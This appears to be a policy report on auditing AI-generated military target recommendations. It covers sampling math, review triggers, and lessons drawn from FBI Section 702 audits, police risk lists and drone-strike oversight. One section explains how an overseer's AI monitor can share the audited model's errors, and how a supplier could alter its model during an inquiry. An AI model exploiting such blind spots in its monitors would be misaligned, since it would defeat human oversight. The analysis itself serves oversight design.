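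Two features of the British rules should not carry over to lethal strikes. The first is the exception for brief opportunities, which would cover most moving targets and many others. An exception for strikes could require evidence that waiting would endanger someone or let an important target escape. The second is the rule that a judge's refusal does not affect the lawfulness of what the agency did beforehand. This protects officials who relied on a warrant in good faith, but for a strike it might be mistaken for immunity. Investigators and courts should still decide whether the strike was lawful, whatever the reviewer decides about the system.

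The compromise adds no review before a strike on a target that will be gone in minutes. Only the approving officer and the military lawyer can refuse the strike in time.

### What 150 records can show

After the event, overseers can read a random sample of the records. If 2 percent of a large set of records have a serious flaw, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, because the chance that all 150 are sound is 0.98^150, or about 5 percent. At half an hour per record, reading the sample takes 75 hours, or about a week's work for two people.

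A sample of 150 files would work almost equally well for 17,000 targets or 170,000, because the size of the campaign hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. But if reviewers recognize the flaw in only 70 percent of the flawed files they review, their chance of finding at least one falls to about 88 percent.

A campaign can contain hundreds of flawed records even when a sample of its files shows none. Finding no flaws in 150 files is good evidence that the rate is below 2 percent, but 2 percent of 17,000 would be 340 flawed records. To show that the rate is likely below 1 percent, the overseer would need about 300 files with no flaws. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If three of the 150 files are flawed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 percent.

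The overseer has to control which records are selected, because the agency could otherwise choose them itself or clean them up beforehand. The agency could first deposit the latest hash of its tamper-evident log, and the overseer would then draw record numbers at random. The overseer should sample approved, rejected and never-displayed recommendations separately. Otherwise most of the sample would come from the largest group, and the overseer might see very few of the others.

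### Triggers for mandatory review

Random selection is good at finding common faults and bad at finding rare disasters. If the Minab strike was one of 17,000, a random 150 would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including it. Some events should therefore lead to a review every time:

- Civilian deaths, including those that residents, journalists or aid groups report but the military's own count misses.
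- Overridden warnings. The commanders who reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike would have set off this trigger even if the missile had hit an empty building.
- Very short approval times. Reviewing the fastest 1 percent of approvals each week would be harder to evade than a fixed time limit, because some approvals will always be the fastest.
- Unusual model behavior, such as twice as many nominations after an update, or different scores for the same building on the same evidence.

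Reviewers can also create triggers themselves. IPCO is building a feature that will let judges flag a warrant for special attention at the next inspection. A reviewer who approved a targeting system with some doubts could similarly flag the kinds of recommendation that caused those doubts.

Triggers cannot replace the random sample, because they find only problems that somebody thought of in advance. The files they flag also don't represent the files as a whole. If 20 percent of the files with overridden warnings are flawed, the overseer needs the random sample to know whether that rate is unusually high. Triggers can also flag too many files to review. If 5 percent of 17,000 records set one off, the overseer would have 850 files to read, which would take 425 hours at half an hour each. The overseer should review files involving deaths and ignored warnings first, and could read only a sample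 of the fast approvals.

### Overseers' own AI

Software can help with this volume. Ordinary programs can do much of the screening without AI, such as finding every approval with a missing name or every image older than 180 days. AI could do harder tasks, such as comparing an analyst's notes with a satellite picture or noticing that two reports describe the same building differently. In late 2024, IPCO began exploring AI tools for its own work, but said it would keep a human in the loop and would not let the software make its decisions.

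Screening could save overseers a lot of time. Suppose 2 percent of 17,000 records are flawed, and a screening tool catches 90 percent of the flawed ones while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the sound ones. It would flag about 1,139 records, of which 306 would be flawed. Reading the flagged records would take about 570 hours, compared with 8,500 for the full set. The tool would also miss 34 flawed records, and the overseer would not know which ones.

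Those 34 may not be random. An overseer's AI may make the same mistakes as the agency's, and then the two systems' agreement will look like confirmation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this "false agreement" and express its rate as:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. In an example with 1,000 false claims that a building is military, the agency's model accepts 10 percent and the overseer's accepts 5 percent. If their errors were independent, both models would accept about five of the same claims. With a correlation of 0.3, both would accept about 25. In the worst case, both would accept 50, which is every false claim the overseer's model accepts.

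Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on simple true-or-false claims. In some comparisons between two models, up to 37 percent of the claims that both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families did little to prevent such errors. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, it cut the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The models' own accuracy also mattered, so an overseer that chose a weaker model just because it came from a different company might gain nothing.

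Other research also suggests that AI models tend to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found even greater similarity between models that share a developer or a base architecture. None of these studies used target files, so the exact figures may not apply to them, but the findings are a good reason not to treat a second AI's review as an independent check.

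Reviewers can catch some shared errors by asking both models about opposite statements, such as "this building was in military use in May" and "this building was not in military use in May". Gorbett and colleagues point out that if both models accept both statements, they must share an error, which reviewers can detect without knowing the right answer. The test misses models that are wrong but consistent. If both models mistook the flour trucks for ammunition trucks, they would accept the first statement, reject the second, and pass.

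An overseer that used the agency's own AI supplier would add a conflict of interest. Lopez reports that Hegseth announced the addition of xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide AI platform. A version of Grok also contributed to Maven workflows in the Iran war. If the Pentagon's inspector general used Grok to screen Maven's records, xAI would in effect be checking its own product. xAI could also change the model during an inquiry, and might learn from its logs which strikes the inspectors were studying. An overseer can avoid these problems by running another developer's model on its own computers, but it would need staff to maintain it.

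Whichever model it uses, the overseer should have people read some of the files that the AI has cleared. If 2 percent of those files were flawed, a random sample of 150 would again be likely to include at least one of them. The readers should not know the AI's verdict beforehand. The overseer could also mix in files with known faults, such as the warehouse record, and count how many the AI catches.

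## Whether access to records has changed what agencies do

No public study measures whether armed forces act differently once overseers can read their AI mission recommendations. The closest evidence comes from older programs whose records an overseer examined: the FBI's searches of intercepted messages, data-driven policing in Los Angeles and Chicago, and CIA drone strikes. The FBI searches have the best statistics and are the clearest case of an error rate that fell while auditors checked the records.

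### Audits of the FBI's searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. The collection included messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. FBI staff could search the Bureau's share for an American's name, phone number or email address, but only if they were looking for foreign intelligence, had specific facts suggesting that the search would find some, and kept the search reasonably narrow.

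Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division checked some of the logged searches. They had to report every violation they found to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges approve the search rules each year. According to the department's inspector general in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), the lawyers found no significant problems in the early years, but violations began to rise in about 2016. Many came from "batch jobs", which ran a long list of search terms under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce many improper searches.

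In October 2018, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Part of the problem was that the FBI, unlike three other agencies, did not require its staff to write down why a search for an American was justified, which made its searches harder for the lawyers to judge.

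Better records did not solve the problem at once. From 2019, the FBI's software required users to give a justification, but they could pick one from a menu. In 2021 the court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts. Meanwhile, the Justice Department reported more violations, including a batch search of over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and another of people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020. *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), from the digital rights group CDT, cites the FBI's repeated rounds of guidance and training to argue that internal measures were not enough.

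The next changes relied less on people remembering the rules. In 2021, the FBI changed its systems so that a search left out Section 702 data unless the user asked for it. Many earlier violations had come from people who did not know they were searching that data. The FBI also replaced the menu with a free-text explanation and required a lawyer's approval for large batches. In 2022, it began requiring senior approval for searches involving politicians or journalists, and in 2023 it introduced penalties for repeated negligence. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 then required a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for nearly every search for an American, and a Justice Department audit of each one within 180 days.

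The number of searches fell steeply over the same period. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives the first figure below, and the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives the others.

| Year | FBI search terms for Americans | Change from the year before | New controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | Not comparable | Senior approval for sensitive searches |
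| 2023 | 57,094 | Down 52 percent | Penalties, and a lawyer's approval for every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Down 90 percent | Approval and audit of each search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Up 34 percent | The 2024 rules, in force all year |

### What the fall in searches can prove

The fall may overstate how much conduct improved. If a batch contained one American and 49 foreigners, the FBI counted all 50 as searches for Americans, so restricting batches would have lowered the total even if staff had looked up as many Americans as before. ODNI attributes the low recent figures largely to technical and policy controls and to individual caution. But several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they were very concerned that staff were skipping searches they should run, and might miss a threat.

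Counts can also rise for reasons that have little to do with oversight. The 2024 law banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, but it let the FBI search for material that prosecutors may have to disclose in court. Searches for such material rose from 113 to 1,081 in a year, partly because they depend on the number and type of criminal cases.

The error rate is a better measure. In the year after the 2024 law, the Justice Department's lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as concerning Americans, and found that 127 of them, or 1.4 percent, broke the rules. Sixty-eight of these failed the legal standard for a search. In 37 of the 68, the user had only mistyped a search term, and in 13 the user had left off a filter or made the search too broad. In the other 18, about one in 500 of the searches reviewed, the user lacked enough facts to justify the search.

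Earlier audits found far more errors. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports the FBI's announcement that its internal auditors found 96 percent compliance after the changes of 2021 and 2022, a "14% improvement" on an audit done before them. The earlier rate was about 82 or 84 percent, depending on how the FBI calculated the improvement. The FBI's auditors and the Justice Department's lawyers used different methods, so their figures do not form a single series, but the fall in violations from about 17 percent to 4 percent is large and came before Congress passed the 2024 law.

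Several changes besides the audits could have reduced violations. The FBI changed its software, approval rules and penalties within a few years, and Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). No comparable group of staff kept working under the old rules, so the effect of each change can't be isolated. Most likely, the audits exposed the violations, the court pressed the FBI to address them, and the new software and approvals prevented most further ones. The inspector general also credits oversight with bringing the problems to light, but relied on the lawyers' judgments instead of rechecking individual searches, and covered only one year.

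### Gaps in the search logs

An audit meant to cover every search for an American misses any that the FBI mislabeled. To test the labels, the lawyers also reviewed 10,667 searches marked as concerning foreigners, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division. They found 149 violations, 64 of which were searches for Americans. Reviewers of mission recommendations would need a similar check, since an agency's records could wrongly credit an analyst with a target that software nominated.

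The logs were also incomplete. The inspector general reported that a filtering tool in the FBI's main search system had generated searches that the Bureau did not track, so the published counts are best read as minimums. Goitein (2026), a critic of the program at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the true number of searches might therefore be much higher than the official one.

Auditors also need to agree with the agency on what counts as an error. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) summarizes an earlier inspector general's report, which found that FBI and Justice Department lawyers often disagreed over basic definitions. Poor communication between them substantially delayed reports of violations to the court. A targeting inspector and a military lawyer could likewise disagree over how old an image may be before an officer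 must ask for a new one.

### The law after April 2026

FISA Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it by ten days and then into June, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but the House rejected a further extension on June 11, and the law lapsed the next day. Surveillance continued because the FISA court had approved another year of collection in March. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in effect until their own expiration dates, with the court still overseeing them. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the expiration date as March 17, 2027. Some members of both parties want to revive the law before the new Congress meets, and Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*,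 describes a plan to do so through the annual defense bill.

The improvement may not last. The duty to audit every search for an American was due to end by April 20, 2026, although the government said in a March fact sheet that reviewers still checked all of them. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and a reorganization announced in 2025 would abolish its senior leader's post. The privacy group EPIC (2026) says that, in a recent ruling, the surveillance court found significant compliance problems. It is hard to tell how serious they are because the court's March order was still unpublished in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

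### Police risk lists in Los Angeles and Chicago

Two American police forces used data to decide which people should get extra attention, in programs that have since ended. Choosing people this way resembles target nomination more closely than a search does. In Los Angeles, the Chronic Offender Program gave people points for factors such as gang membership, arrests for violent crime and recent contacts with the police. Officers then watched the people with the highest totals. The department also used PredPol, commercial software that forecast where property crimes would occur.

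The police department's inspector general, Mark Smith, reviewed both programs in March 2019 for the civilian commission that oversees the force. He could examine the department's data and question its staff, and he reviewed the programs as a whole rather than a single complaint. Officers had used inconsistent criteria to put people on the list. About 44 percent of those listed had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and roughly half had no arrest involving a gun. Inconsistent records made it difficult to judge whether either program had reduced crime.

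The department had suspended the list in August 2018, during the review. It ended the wider operation that included the list in April 2019, a month after the report, and dropped PredPol a year later, when the police chief cited the financial strain of the pandemic. The review probably hastened the first two decisions, but the department was also under pressure from local campaigners, who had protested against the programs and sued for their records.

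Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or attacker. One version the city released covered almost 400,000 people. In January 2020, the city's inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, published an advisory on the list and a successor model. He found that the scores were unreliable, that officers were not properly trained to use them, and that controls on who could see them were weak. The police may also have treated people more harshly because of arrests that had never led to a conviction.

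The Chicago police had stopped using both models on November 1, 2019, almost three months before the advisory came out. Ferguson's inquiry may have influenced that decision, but federal grants had paid to develop the models, so money may have mattered too. Because the scores were unreliable, someone reading the files later could not tell how often the police had singled out the wrong people.

Overseers can learn some things from a comparison group that they cannot learn from reviewing poor files. Researchers at the RAND Corporation compared 426 people on an early version of Chicago's list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that police had used the list to find suspects after a shooting, rather than to prevent one. An overseer who checked only whether each score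 followed from the data would have missed this. In a targeting system, an overseer could similarly find out what officers did with high-scoring candidates they never struck, such as placing them under surveillance.

### Committee review of drone strikes

The Senate and House intelligence committees had access to something close to a recommendation record. Senator Dianne Feinstein, then chair of the Senate committee, said in February 2013 that her committee received key details shortly after every strike in the government's targeted killing program. Its staff had also held 35 monthly meetings with officials to review strike records, including video. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2012 that staff from both committees went to CIA headquarters to watch recordings of the previous month's strikes, and sometimes saw intercepted calls and the agency's assessments of who had died.

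This review was frequent and detailed, but it depended on what the CIA kept and chose to show. Feinstein said that civilian deaths had typically been in the single digits each year, based on executive branch figures that the committee had done its best to verify. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organization that tracked the strikes, published much higher estimates for some years. The two may have disagreed over who counted as a civilian, and aerial video often cannot show whether someone was one.

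Critics say the committees rarely forced a correction visible to outsiders. They could have held investigative hearings or restricted the program by law, but they mostly supported it. In 2014, senators dropped an intelligence bill's requirement for an annual public count of people killed by drones, after the director of national intelligence objected. In January 2015, a strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, whose presence the CIA had not detected. Later that year, Feinstein again called for an annual public count. President Obama ordered one in 2016, and President Trump revoked the order in 2019.

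The criticism may be too harsh, since a committee can win changes in private. The Bureau's estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan fell sharply between 2010 and 2013, while the monthly reviews were under way. But the number of strikes also fell, the White House tightened its rules, and relations with Pakistan worsened. Without the minutes of those meetings, outsiders cannot tell whether questions from committee staff prevented any deaths.

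The same Senate committee achieved more with the CIA's interrogation program. Its staff went through more than six million pages of records, and in December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. A year later, Congress limited all agencies to the interrogation methods in an Army manual. The program had already ended, which made it easier to criticize and describe publicly, and the new law mostly made an existing presidential order permanent. Still, the staff could search documents for themselves, and other legislators could read what they found.

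### Conditions for effective review

Five conditions help to explain the different results:

| Condition | FBI searches | Los Angeles | Chicago | Drone strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Mostly, but with some untracked searches | No, inconsistent | No, unreliable scores | Unknown |
| Staff able to read them | Specialist lawyers | Professional investigators | Professional investigators | Committee staff, relying on CIA explanations |
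| Repeated review | Yes, for more than a decade | One main review | One main review | Monthly |
| Power to impose consequences | Court could reject the rules | Civilian commission could change policy | Advice only | Congress could legislate, but seldom did |
| Public reporting | Annual counts and redacted rulings | Full report | Full advisory | Very little |

The drone reviews are the best evidence that seeing the records is not enough to change what an agency does. Staff looked at original material every month, but they had no visible way to make the CIA change a practice except by persuading legislators, who mostly approved of the program. In the FBI case, the lawyers could send each violation to a court that had to approve the search rules every year. Violations still remained widespread for about five years after the lawyers first noticed the rise, so even a body that can impose consequences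 may be slow to do so.

Repeated review matters because a first fix often fails. If the Justice Department's lawyers had stopped in 2019, they would have reported that the FBI now recorded its justifications, and nobody would have learned that choosing a justification from a menu was a poor substitute for giving reasons. In Los Angeles and Chicago, the police ended the programs instead of repairing them, so reviewers there did not face this problem in the same way.

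The effect of public reporting is harder to assess. It let outsiders challenge the FBI's figures and gave legislators a reason to act, but it also makes success easier to see. Outsiders would struggle to tell a secret review that worked perfectly from one that achieved nothing. The table covers only four cases, which differ in many other ways, so it cannot show that any single condition is essential.

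Section 702 also had the advantage of an expiry date. The government needed Congress to renew the law, and critics used each deadline to demand more. The 2018 renewal required a record of every search term used for an American, as well as search rules that the court had to review. The 2024 renewal added the approvals and audits. But expiry is also risky, because the statute that lapsed in June contained many of the controls along with the power to collect.

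### Where target recommendations differ

An auditor can often judge a search from the log alone. If the approved form says "Smith" and the user typed "Smyth", the search broke the rules. An auditor can see from the record of the warehouse strike that an officer spent 50 seconds on an old image, but not that the building held flour. To find that out, someone has to compare the record with other intelligence, which may also be wrong. An error rate for target recommendations would therefore be much less certain than the FBI's 1.4 percent.

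The FBI audits also examined a person's choice, and auditors did not have to determine whether software had steered that person toward it. This may change even for surveillance. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* urges legislators to ask whether the court has received a full description of every AI system in the Section 702 program. If software began to propose search terms, the existing logs would show what the analyst searched for but could miss the suggestion that prompted it. The police lists are a closer match on this point, but they were used at the speed of ordinary police work and led to stops and arrests, which a court can review, rather than to strikes.

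Wartime strikes are also far more numerous than the FBI's searches for Americans. The Justice Department's lawyers had about 25 of these searches to check each day. In the Iran war, US and Israeli forces struck almost twice as many targets in 40 days as the FBI ran such searches in a year. Full audits became practical for the FBI partly because the number of searches had already collapsed, and a wartime commander is unlikely to accept a 94 percent fall in strikes to get better records. Fewer strikes also would not prove that officers were choosing targets more carefully, since they might be rejecting lawful targets out of caution, much as FBI staff may have skipped useful searches.

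The people affected also differ in how they can defend themselves. Some of the FBI's improper searches were for members of Congress, and the 2024 law now generally requires the Bureau to tell members when it searches for their names. A court could enforce Americans' constitutional rights even if they never learned of the search. A family abroad whose house appears on a target list has no judge reviewing the targeting rules every year.
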